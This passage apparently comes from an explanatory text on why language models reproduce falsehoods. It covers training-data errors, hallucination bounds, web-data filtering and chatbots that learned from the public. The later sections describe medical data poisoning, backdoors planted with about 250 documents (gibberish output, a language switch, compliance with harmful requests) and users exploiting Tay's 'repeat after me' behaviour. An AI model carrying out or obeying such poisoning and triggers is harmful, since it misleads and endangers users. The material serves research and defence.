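| 3.5M | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
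| 12M | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26M | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86M | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

When the errors are random, an 86M-parameter model assigns 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, nine points more than its frequency explains. In the pairwise test, the excess is 37 points. In a second corpus, each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution. A model of the same size trained on that corpus assigns 59.4% to the correct solution, and the advantage there is already visible at 12M parameters.

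A small model assigns some probability to strings that never occur in its training text, and the sum over all possible errors includes that probability. The low shares for the smaller models therefore do not mean that they favour errors. Krestnikov also trained models on a related corpus with no false solutions, where the share should be 100%. The 86M model reached 99.7%, but the 3.5M model reached only 64.1%.

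Correct solutions have no advantage at any size over solutions that follow the consistent false rule. The shares are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average. A model computes the probability of a string by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, so shorter strings tend to score higher. The share is close to 50% among solutions of equal length.

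Once a consistent error becomes more common than the truth, the model favors it. When a false rule produced 60% of the solutions, the smallest models gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs. When it produced 80%, they did so in 90% of pairs. Comparing pairs is sound here because a single rule produces only one wrong solution per problem. Random errors have a different effect when they are in the majority. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied the training frequencies would give the correct solution 20% of the probability. At 86M parameters, the model gave it 36.1%, or 31.4% among solutions of equal length.

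Splitting probability among many errors distorts the pairwise test, but it also helps a model write out correct answers. If the correct solution has 50% and ten errors share the rest, greedy decoding produces the correct one every time. Under greedy decoding, the 86M models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of 500 test problems, while those trained with the consistent rule solved 35.5%. The gap was 10 points even at 3.5M parameters, where the summed share shows no preference for the truth.

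### Errors that a model can predict

Errors can escape filtering without following one simple rule, as long as the model can learn which error comes next. In another of Krestnikov's experiments, the wrong solution to a multiplication was the true product plus one of ten fixed offsets. In one corpus, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the offset, so a final 3 might always give the same offset. In others, two or three digits together determined it, which is harder to learn. In a comparison corpus, the errors were chosen at random. Krestnikov scored all the corpora against the same list of about 17 possible wrong solutions per problem.

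A model with 474 million parameters assigned 54.9% of the probability to the correct solution when the errors were random, and 43.4% when one digit revealed the error. When two or three digits revealed it, the figure was about 49%. The difference between random and one-digit errors was similar in every model from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

The correct solution held 43.4% of the probability across the whole list, but 65.1% when compared only with the wrong solution that the digit selected. The other wrong solutions account for the low total, so these models may just have been less sure of the arithmetic. Krestnikov could not tell whether that was the reason, because the two corpora contained different problems and the saved results did not include absolute probabilities.

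One false rule was an exception to the result on consistent errors. It added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the derivation correct. Although this rule was as consistent as the other false rules, models still favored the correct solution 55.6% of the time at 86M parameters and 62.6% at 3.5M. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it remains unclear when a model will favor correct solutions over consistent errors.

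The idea behind the project, which gives the paper its title, is that training might favour the truth because it is shorter to describe. Lowering the loss is mathematically equivalent to compressing the text into fewer bits, and one correct rule compresses thousands of solutions, while random errors have to be stored one by one. If training does favour shorter descriptions, the correct rule should gain probability as the false rule has more constants to store. Krestnikov varied the number of constants from 1 to 64. At 86M parameters, the correct solution's share did not rise. It was 55.6% with one constant, 51.9% with four, 52.6% with 16 and 51.3% with 64. Krestnikov now treats compression as a possible interpretation that the experiments did not confirm.

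The work is a single-author preprint, almost entirely on artificial mathematics, and its largest models are tiny by current standards. Network design may matter too, since a 413-million-parameter model of an older type assigned the higher probability to the correct solution over one with random errors only 51.2% of the time. In one test on ordinary prose, Krestnikov took Wikipedia paragraphs and systematically swapped names in half of the training text, replacing "France" with "Japan" and "Paris" with "Tokyo", for example. The models gave the genuine paragraph the higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs. That agrees with the mathematical result, though few of the paired paragraphs had the same length.

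### Popular misconceptions

Popular misconceptions resemble the consistent false rule, because many people make the same mistake in the same words. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The questions test for what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

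The best model Lin and colleagues tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access did so on 94%. Because "No comment" counts as truthful, they also counted answers that were both true and informative. The model gave such answers to 21% of the questions and the person to 87%.

Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Frequency copying predicts this, because a larger model reproduces its training text more accurately, including the errors that many texts share. The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions may also have contributed. They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more with that experience in mind.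 Some questions may therefore have exploited other weaknesses of that model, such as trouble with unusual phrasing. However, larger models did better on questions that had the same sentence structure but involved no misconception, which counts against this explanation.

These results describe models that had mainly learned to imitate text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites studies showing that further training makes models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Evidence on recent models is more limited. *TriEval* (2026) put 30 of the questions to four models in multiple-choice form. Llama 3 8B got 40% right, Mistral 7B got 63% and a third model got 83%. Claude Haiku scored zero because it wrote explanations and the scoring program accepted only single letters. With 30 questions, a score of 63% has a margin of error of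 about 17 points either way. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on the answers. The models were still most often misled by questions about widely repeated cultural myths.

### Errors that remain when the text is true

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model will produce some falsehoods, usually called hallucinations, even if its training text contains no errors and therefore no contradictions. Their argument concerns the base model, which is trained only to predict the next word, and compares writing with a simpler task.

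The simpler task is to look at a plausible piece of text and decide whether it is valid. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones. In the test, half of the items come from the training distribution, which is all valid, and half are drawn evenly from E. Any language model can take this test. Count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false texts, and as false otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of items that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?") and err is the probability that the model produces a false text when it writes, then

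err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the probability that a text drawn from the training distribution lies above the cutoff and the probability that a text written by the model does.

The proof adds up the two mistakes that the model can make in the test. The first is accepting false texts. Each accepted text has a probability above 1/|E|, so the accepted share of E can't be larger than the probability that the model writes one of those texts. The second is rejecting valid texts, which make up the share of the training distribution below the cutoff. If δ is small, about the same share of the model's own writing lies below the cutoff. Each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so if |V| is much smaller than |E|, hardly any of that writing can be valid and nearly all of it must be false. The factor of 2 appears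 because each kind of mistake affects one half of the test.

For example, suppose the model knows nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the cutoff is 1/364, and the model rejects every date, including the true one. It is wrong on the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is 0. The inequality then gives an error of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the error rate of a random guess among 365 dates. If the model knows the birthday, err_iiv is 0 and the inequality doesn't require any errors.

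Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text, and they expect the mistakes in real text to raise the error rate further. Their assumption about calibration matters more. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but its δ is large because its output looks nothing like the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that next-word training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a nonzero δ could lower its loss by scaling all the probabilities above the cutoff up or down. Later training can undo this. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

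### Facts that appear only once

A base model's minimum error rate on facts such as birthdays depends on how many of them appear only once in the training text. This link is an old result in statistics. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species seen only once, about 20% of future sightings will probably be of species not yet on the list. Similarly, the share of facts that occur once in a corpus estimates how often the model will need a fact it has never seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) first applied this result to language models, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and "I don't know" answers. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a base model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

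That figure leaves out the correction terms in the theorem, which are

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of one-off facts, |E| is now the number of false answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays with sr = 20% and δ = 0, a billion examples guarantee an error rate of about 19%, but a million guarantee only about 8%. The theorem also assumes that the correct answers are random and independent, so that knowing one birthday says nothing about another, and that each fact has only one wording.

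In a peer-reviewed version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) state that one-off details lead to unavoidable errors but recurring regularities such as grammar do not. No rule lets a model work out an unknown birthday, but Krestnikov's problems follow regularities, so a model that has learned the rules of algebra can solve one it has never seen.

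### Replies to the argument

Several papers have tested or qualified the link between one-off facts and errors. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical". *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the link empirically and found that its strength varies considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations in which changing the share of novel facts in the training set changed the hallucination rate as the theory predicts. The direction of the effect therefore has some support, but the formula can't be relied on for an exact error rate. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the basic bound from 2023 becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen facts. To remove that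 limit, the 2023 paper needs a further assumption about how probability is spread over the facts.

Other researchers disagree about whether hallucinations are inevitable. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies to an older argument from computation theory that every model must fail on infinitely many inputs. The paper shows that the probability of a hallucination can still be made arbitrarily small, given enough good data and a suitable algorithm. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues, because more data can leave fewer facts unseen. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) accepts inevitability but rejects the computational argument for it, partly because that argument needs an infinite set of inputs. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes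 a structural obstacle separate from the statistical one. It also cites a proof that an automatic detector cannot learn to recognise hallucinations from correct examples alone, but can if experts also supply labelled errors.

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, likewise says that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues blame grading for how seldom models do so. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t = 0.9, the deduction is nine points. If a model is 90% sure, the expected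 score from answering is then 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points, the same as from declining.

Missing facts can't explain every false answer from a chatbot, however. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined the probabilities behind false answers from instruction-trained models. In 16% to 47% of these cases, the model had given substantial probability to the correct answer but produced a wrong one. This share was higher in larger models.

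A model's errors about one-off facts tend to vary when the question is repeated. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Someone who saw all three answers would know not to rely on any one of them. Repeating the question about the broken mirror doesn't expose the error in this way if the model has learned the same superstition from thousands of pages.

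## Filtering web text, and falsehoods planted in it

A language model copies the frequencies in its training text, so developers can influence what it learns by choosing that text. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes typical collections of trillions of tokens and says that checking them manually is too laborious to be practical. Developers therefore rely on quality filters, which are rules and classifiers that automatically select which pages to keep.

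### From web page to training text

Companies often keep their filtering methods secret. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and data, is an exception. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) documented the pipeline they built there to filter 96 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive.

Two invented pages show what the pipeline does. One is a well-written school lesson with the false claim that summer is warm because the Earth is then closest to the Sun. The Earth is closest in early January, and the seasons come from the tilt of its axis. The other is a forum page where someone gives the right answer in short lines without full stops ("its the tilt", "australia has winter when we have summer").

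A program first extracts the text of each page, leaving out menus and other boilerplate. Basic rules then remove adult sites, pages that don't seem to be in English and pages full of repetition. Both invented pages could pass these rules.

The next step removes near-duplicates with a method called MinHash. A program breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 short fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. A single fingerprint matches with probability s, the share of the two pages' combined runs that appear in both, so the probability of finding a duplicate is

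1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is 5% for s = 0.5, 77% for s = 0.75 and over 99.9% for s = 0.9. The program keeps one page at random from each cluster of duplicates. If one site has corrected a wrong figure in an article and another still carries the old version, the two pages are near-duplicates, and the program is as likely to keep the old version as the new one.

Removing copies limits one source of false frequencies, since an article copied by a hundred sites would otherwise count a hundred times. It doesn't help when a hundred people state the same misconception in their own words. Penedo and colleagues also found that deduplication can remove too much. When they deduplicated across all 96 snapshots, the oldest ones shrank by up to 90%, and the model trained on the result hardly improved. In a snapshot from 2013, the remaining 10% was worse training text than the 90% they had removed, with more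 advertisements and lists of keywords. Deduplicating each snapshot separately gave better models, so they kept that method, which means that a page that stays online for years can still appear many times.

Three further rules, about layout, remove a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, or if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines. Penedo and colleagues chose these three from 16 candidates because they raised the benchmark scores of small test models the most. The forum page fails the punctuation rule, and the lesson passes all three.

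| After this step | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction and basic rules | 36 trillion |
| Removal of near-duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Layout rules and similar filters (FineWeb) | 15 trillion |
| Educational score of at least 3 (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

### The educational score

The last row of the table depends on a classifier. Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to concentrate on knowledge at primary and middle school level, so that it would not favour highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model on 410,000 of these ratings and used it to score all 15 trillion tokens. On the remaining 50,000 pages, the smaller model identified those that Llama had given at least 3 points with an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of selected pages that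 Llama had rated that highly with the share of all such pages that the classifier selected. The score therefore measures agreement with Llama's ratings, and nobody checked whether the pages' statements were true.

Penedo and colleagues measured the benefit by training models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each data set. FineWeb-Edu raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects, from 33% to 37%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. The model trained on the filtered text also learned faster, reaching 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, the next best data set on that test, needed 300 billion.

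These gains don't show that the filter removed falsehoods. Text with more school science per page would raise the scores even if the share of false statements stayed the same. The threshold was a compromise between benchmarks, because stricter filtering improved results on knowledge questions but worsened them on other benchmarks. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another data set built from FineWeb, notes that a threshold of 2 instead of 3 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens.

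Earlier filters had brought similar benefits. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports improvements of 1% to 6% on most categories of question answering, even though filtering left less text to train on. But it reports that models became more prone to toxic output whether researchers kept the high-scoring pages or the low-scoring ones. A single score could not explain that result, and the paper recommends that future filters measure several kinds of quality.

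### What resemblance to good text measures

FineWeb-Edu's classifier is trained to predict ratings, but many other pipelines train a classifier to tell a small reference set of supposedly good text from ordinary web pages. They then keep the pages that the classifier scores as most likely to come from the reference set. For GPT-3, the reference set was Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. DataComp-LM, a large open data set from 2024, used explanations from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five" and OpenHermes, a collection of instructions with answers.

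Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, work out what such a classifier measures. If it is as accurate as possible, and trains on equal numbers of pages from both sides, its score for a page x is

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is the page's probability in the reference set and p_web(x) its probability on the web. Only the ratio of the two matters. Suppose that school lessons make up 1% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web. Their ratio is 100 and their score 0.99. If news reports make up 5% of both, their ratio is 1 and their score 0.5, although the reference set contains five times as many news reports as lessons. A high score therefore means that a page is typical of the reference set and unusual for the web.

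The formula has no term for truth. The false lesson about the seasons would score lower than a true one only if its mistake were rarer in the reference set than on the web and the classifier could detect the difference. The classifier that Nait Saada and colleagues used receives each page as a summary of 384 numbers, and that summary probably changes very little when "tilt" becomes "distance".

Their experiments confirm that the score is an imperfect guide even to resemblance. They trained models of 350 million parameters on web text filtered with five different reference sets. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, and accuracy was highest when the reference set was ARC-Easy itself. With most of the other reference sets, however, stricter filtering eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference text, in two cases worse than a model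 trained on unfiltered pages. This happens because strict filtering by the ratio favours only the part of the reference set that is least like the web.

Nait Saada and colleagues then tried a stricter definition of quality. By this definition, training on clean text should sometimes prepare a model for messy text better than training on messy text does, because clean text is easier to learn from. They saw this effect with documents they had mixed from clean and messy material, but not with pages the classifiers had ranked as better or worse. They conclude that these classifiers measure something close to style or subject.

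### Do filters recognise reliable sources?

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description and tested it against factual reliability. They scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable. The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value means any cutoff score would keep nearly the same share of each group, within about two percentage points. The test gives no sign that the filter selects for truth, but it can't show how the filter treats individual false statements, because the ratings apply to whole outlets and an unreliable outlet also prints true articles.

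The score depended far more on subject and style. Among opinion pieces in American school newspapers, articles about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5. Gururangan and colleagues also scored 12,100 essays from an English-language exam. The question a candidate answered predicted the score much better than the examiners' mark did. Essays about advertising scored highest, while essays on group travel, a question that invited personal stories, scored low.

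Newer filters may do better, because the language models that rate pages have learned many facts. *Gaperon* (2025), which documents a family of English and French models, includes content accuracy in its rating criteria and defines it as factual reliability and the use of credible sources. The Gaperon team trained a classifier on a language model's ratings, as Penedo and colleagues had done, and it reached an F1 score of 75%. However, the classifier outputs one overall quality label, so good style can make up for poor accuracy. A rating model that is given only the page also can't catch a falsehood it has learned as fact, and popular misconceptions are the ones it is most likely to have learned.

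Researchers still usually judge a filter by the benchmark score of a model trained on its output. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares filters by training a one-billion-parameter model on 103 billion tokens selected by each filter. Removing falsehoods raises a filter's score on such a test only if the benchmark includes questions about them.

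Filtering for truth may not be enough either, at least in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on two sets of text. The first contained only claims supported by reference documents, and the second contained claims classified as true from the model's internal signals. The second set had fewer supported claims, but the model trained on it produced text that was more factual. This may be because training a model to state facts it hasn't already learned teaches it to guess.

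### Planted medical falsehoods

People can also plant errors on purpose, either on web pages or in conversations that a system learns from, as bad-faith users of some early chatbots did. Planted articles can all make the same false claim, a shared error like Krestnikov's consistent false rule. Their writers can also imitate the style of the text that filters keep.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues tested how planted falsehoods affect a model's medical answers. They simulated an attack on a popular training data set, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The main result, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, was that harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8% when the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens,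 or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation in 2,000 articles. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, this rise appeared in answers to adversarial prompts, which are questions designed to bring out bad answers.

If a model copies frequencies, the effect of planted falsehoods depends on their share of the training text on that subject, not their share of the whole data set. One million false tokens about vaccines would be only 0.001% of a data set of 100 billion tokens. But if ten million of those tokens were about vaccines, the false ones would make up a tenth of the text on the subject.

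The review adds that the poisoned model's results on standard benchmarks did not change. Those tests cover many subjects, so a model that has learned falsehoods about one of them may lose only a few points. Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) reports that neither further training nor giving the model documents to consult solved the problem.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

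As a remedy, Alber and colleagues compared the model's answers with biomedical knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things, such as "metformin – treats – type 2 diabetes". A program can break an answer into claims of this form and look for each link in the graph. If an answer recommends metformin for measles, the program finds no such link and flags the claim.

In the study, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages (its recall), and about 80% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). The review gives the precision as 81.3%, but the recall and the F1 score of 85.7% that it also reports imply 80.3%. For every 1,000 harmful passages, the check would catch 919, miss 81 and wrongly flag a little over 200 harmless ones. If harmful passages are rarer in everyday use than in the test, a larger share of the flags will be false.

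The method suits medicine because specialists have spent decades agreeing on names for diseases and drugs and recording how they are related. Many medical claims can also be expressed as a link between two things, though a claim that a drug helps only patients over 60, at a low dose and for a few weeks, fits less well. No comparable graph exists for local news, a politician's motives or what happened at a meeting last night. Graphs also lag behind discoveries, so a missing link may mean that a claim is false or that it is new, the same ambiguity as in the sentence about Kazakhstan's capital. The program screens answers but leaves the false claims in the model's weights, where they can affect any answer that nobody checks.

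### A fixed number of planted documents

Large models train on more text than small ones, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the extra text did not dilute the effect of planted documents for one simple behaviour. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In most of them, 250 or 500 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a chosen phrase. The model produced gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in the prompt and behaved normally otherwise.

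With 250 planted documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack failed. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, and found that its success also depended on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the data. The same was true when they planted examples in fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

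Souly and colleagues tested backdoor phrases, which are rare or absent in clean text, so no amount of clean text contradicts what a model learns about them from the planted documents. Their result doesn't show that 250 pages can teach a model a falsehood, because a false claim about vaccines, for example, competes with every true page on vaccines. If a model copies frequencies, 250 false pages would dominate a subject with only 100 true pages, making up 71% of the text, but would hardly matter for a subject with 100,000, where they would make up 0.25%. The effect of planted pages should therefore depend on their number relative to the true pages on the same subject, which Souly and colleagues did not test.

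The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. In one experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says it remains unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as bypassing safety rules.

### Labelling sources instead of deleting them

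Deleting doubtful pages also deletes the true statements on them, including the forum user's answer about the seasons. *Factuality of Large Language Models* describes how Touvron and colleagues instead kept a mixed collection but included documents from the most reliable sources more often. Developers could also keep every page and mark its source, so that the model can learn to treat sources differently.

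Suppose that 1,000 pages answer a question, and 400 of them are right. Reliable sources account for 220 pages, of which 200 are right. The other 780 pages include 200 right answers and 580 wrong ones. A model that copies frequencies would then give the right answer these probabilities:

| Treatment of the pages | Pages kept | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 40% |
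| Reliable pages counted three times | 1,000 | 56% |
| All other pages deleted | 220 | 91% |
| Every page labelled | 1,000 | 91% after a "reliable" label, 26% after the other |

Labelling gives the same result as deletion on this question, and the model can still learn other things from the pages that deletion would remove. But the benefit depends on having a label in the prompt. Without one, the model has to infer what kind of source it is imitating, and it may imitate the wrong kind.

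In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) investigate the more ambitious idea that a model could learn which sources to trust. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit when it arises as a side effect of ordinary training. If one source's statements keep agreeing with the text that follows and another's don't, relying on the first source lowers the loss. A model might then come to rely on that source for new facts. They experimented with language models and with the handwritten digits of MNIST, and they present the effect as a possibility, not an established property of language models.

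This kind of learning needs training text that shows which sources are right. If reliable and unreliable sources repeat the same misconception, the labels don't help identify it as false. A label also applies to everything a source publishes, including text added by outsiders. Many quality filters use Wikipedia as an example of good text, but anyone can edit it, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of its tokens.

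## Tay and BlenderBot 3: chatbots that learned from the public

When a public chatbot learns from its conversations, outsiders can alter its training text, as they can by editing Wikipedia. People who want to spread falsehoods can talk to the chatbot instead of planting pages and waiting for a developer to collect them. Microsoft announced such a chatbot, Tay, in 2016. Meta released another, BlenderBot 3, in 2022, this time with methods for dealing with hostile users.

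### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 as a Twitter account that imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American. The company called it an experiment in "conversational understanding", according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). It promised that Tay would learn how to talk to people but said little about learning facts. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* quotes Microsoft researcher Kati London as saying, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets". Walker (2016), a journalist at Reason, gives a longer version of the quote, in which London explains that "smarter" means speaking to each person more appropriately. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to specific people.

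Users soon found that Tay would repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me". BuzzFeed News describes a user who tried to provoke an antisemitic remark and, when Tay declined to comment, switched to "repeat after me". Word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, and other people joined in. Tay had some filters for vulgar language, but they didn't prevent this.

Tay signed off shortly after midnight, about 16 hours after launch and after more than 96,000 tweets. Microsoft deleted many of the offensive ones and blamed a coordinated effort by some users. It apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). A week after the launch, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on during testing, and Fortune (2016) reported that the account flooded the feeds of over 200,000 followers with "You are too fast, please take a rest". Microsoft took it offline again and later released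 a different chatbot, Zo.

### How much Tay learned

There is only weak evidence for the usual account that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist within a day. The Verge found that in many of the worst tweets, Tay was repeating a sentence on command, which requires no learning because the sentence is already in the context. BuzzFeed News states that Tay absorbed users' remarks and began to repeat them on its own, but most of the examples it shows follow the "repeat after me" pattern.

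It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft built in Tay's "repeat after me" function or Tay acquired it. Exploring Possibility Space's 2016 blog post *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* traces it to ALICE, an old open-source chatbot library whose hand-written rules match patterns in a user's message to replies. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* agrees and blames poor quality control for leaving the rule in. If they are right, the most notorious part of Tay's behaviour did not come from machine learning. But both bloggers worked from outside the company, and their explanation is a conjecture.

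Tay also made offensive remarks that nobody had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler". The reply may have come from users' tweets that day or from the public data Microsoft had used to build the bot. The only way to find out would be to compare Tay with a copy from before the launch. Within 15 hours, Tay both called feminism a "cult" and announced "i love feminism now". A model trained on contradictory tweets might do that, but so might a program that picks stored replies without learning anything. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* concluded at the time that it was unclear how much Tay had learned from its users.

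### BlenderBot 3 and its feedback buttons

Meta's researchers knew about Tay when they put their own chatbot on a public website in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and keep notes about the user. Each of its messages had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons underneath. A user who pressed thumbs-down could choose a reason: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, spam, or something else. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, so that Meta could collect written comments as well as votes.

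Only adults in the United States could take part, and they first had to agree that Meta could release selected conversations for research, with identifying details removed. Users could untick a box to keep a conversation from being recorded. A safety classifier and a keyword list checked messages from both the user and the bot, and the bot changed the subject if either check found a problem.

BlenderBot 3 did not change its weights during a chat. Meta planned to train later versions on large batches of public conversations, which would leave time to filter them. The first version learned instead from paid workers who had chatted with earlier models and given several kinds of feedback. Shuster and colleagues tested each kind on BlenderBot 2, the previous model, which gave good responses 33.2% of the time. Using thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to choose among candidate replies raised this to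 36.1%, training on written comments to 37.0%, and corrections to a particular step, such as a better search query, to 42.0%. A vote doesn't identify the mistake, so the model learns less from it than from a correction.

### Judging a message or judging its author

Meta also needed a way to filter out bad feedback. In a sample of the public chats, paid workers judged 31% of users' messages to be poor quality, and 42% of those, or 13% of the total, to be rude or inappropriate. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examines how to learn from such a mixture of "helpers" and "trolls".

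Ju and colleagues took messages reliably labeled "safe" or "unsafe" and assigned about ten to each simulated user. Half of the users were helpers, whose labels stayed correct. The other half were trolls, and in the main experiment the researchers reversed 80% of the trolls' labels. About 40% of all labels were therefore wrong, which leaves a fifth of the signal by the (1 − 2η) formula. The researchers trained a classifier on 200 of these messages and tested it on 1,000 with correct labels. Their error rate weights safe and unsafe messages equally, so guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

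The message-level method resembles confident learning. It removes a message if the out-of-sample prediction differs from the user's label. The best user-level method goes further:

1. Predict each message's label with a classifier that hasn't trained on that message.
2. For each user, work out the share of labels that differ from the predictions.
3. If that share is above a chosen threshold, remove all of the user's messages.
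4. For the remaining users, remove only the messages whose labels differ from the predictions.
5. Train the final classifier on what is left.

Suppose a user submits the message "You must be great fun at parties" and labels it safe. The message could be a compliment or an insult, and the classifier rates it slightly more likely to be unsafe than safe. Suppose also that the classifier is right about 70% of messages, close to what Ju and colleagues measured without any filtering. It will then disagree with 30% of a helper's labels. For a troll who reverses 80% of labels, it will disagree with 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. If half of all users are trolls, a single disagreement means the user has a 67% chance of being a troll, which is too uncertain to justify removing them.

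If the same user adds twenty more messages and 13 of the 21 labels differ from the classifier's predictions, the odds are about 95 to 1 that the user is a troll, provided that its mistakes are independent. The table shows what happens if a developer removes every user whose labels differ from the predictions more than half the time.

| Messages per user | Helpers wrongly removed | Trolls removed |
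|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 62% |
| 3 | 22% | 68% |
| 9 | 10% | 77% |
| 21 | 3% | 87% |

The extra messages don't reveal what the remark about parties meant. They show only that its label came from an unreliable source.

Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which scores each message x by

score(x) = α·f(x) + (1 − α)·g(x)

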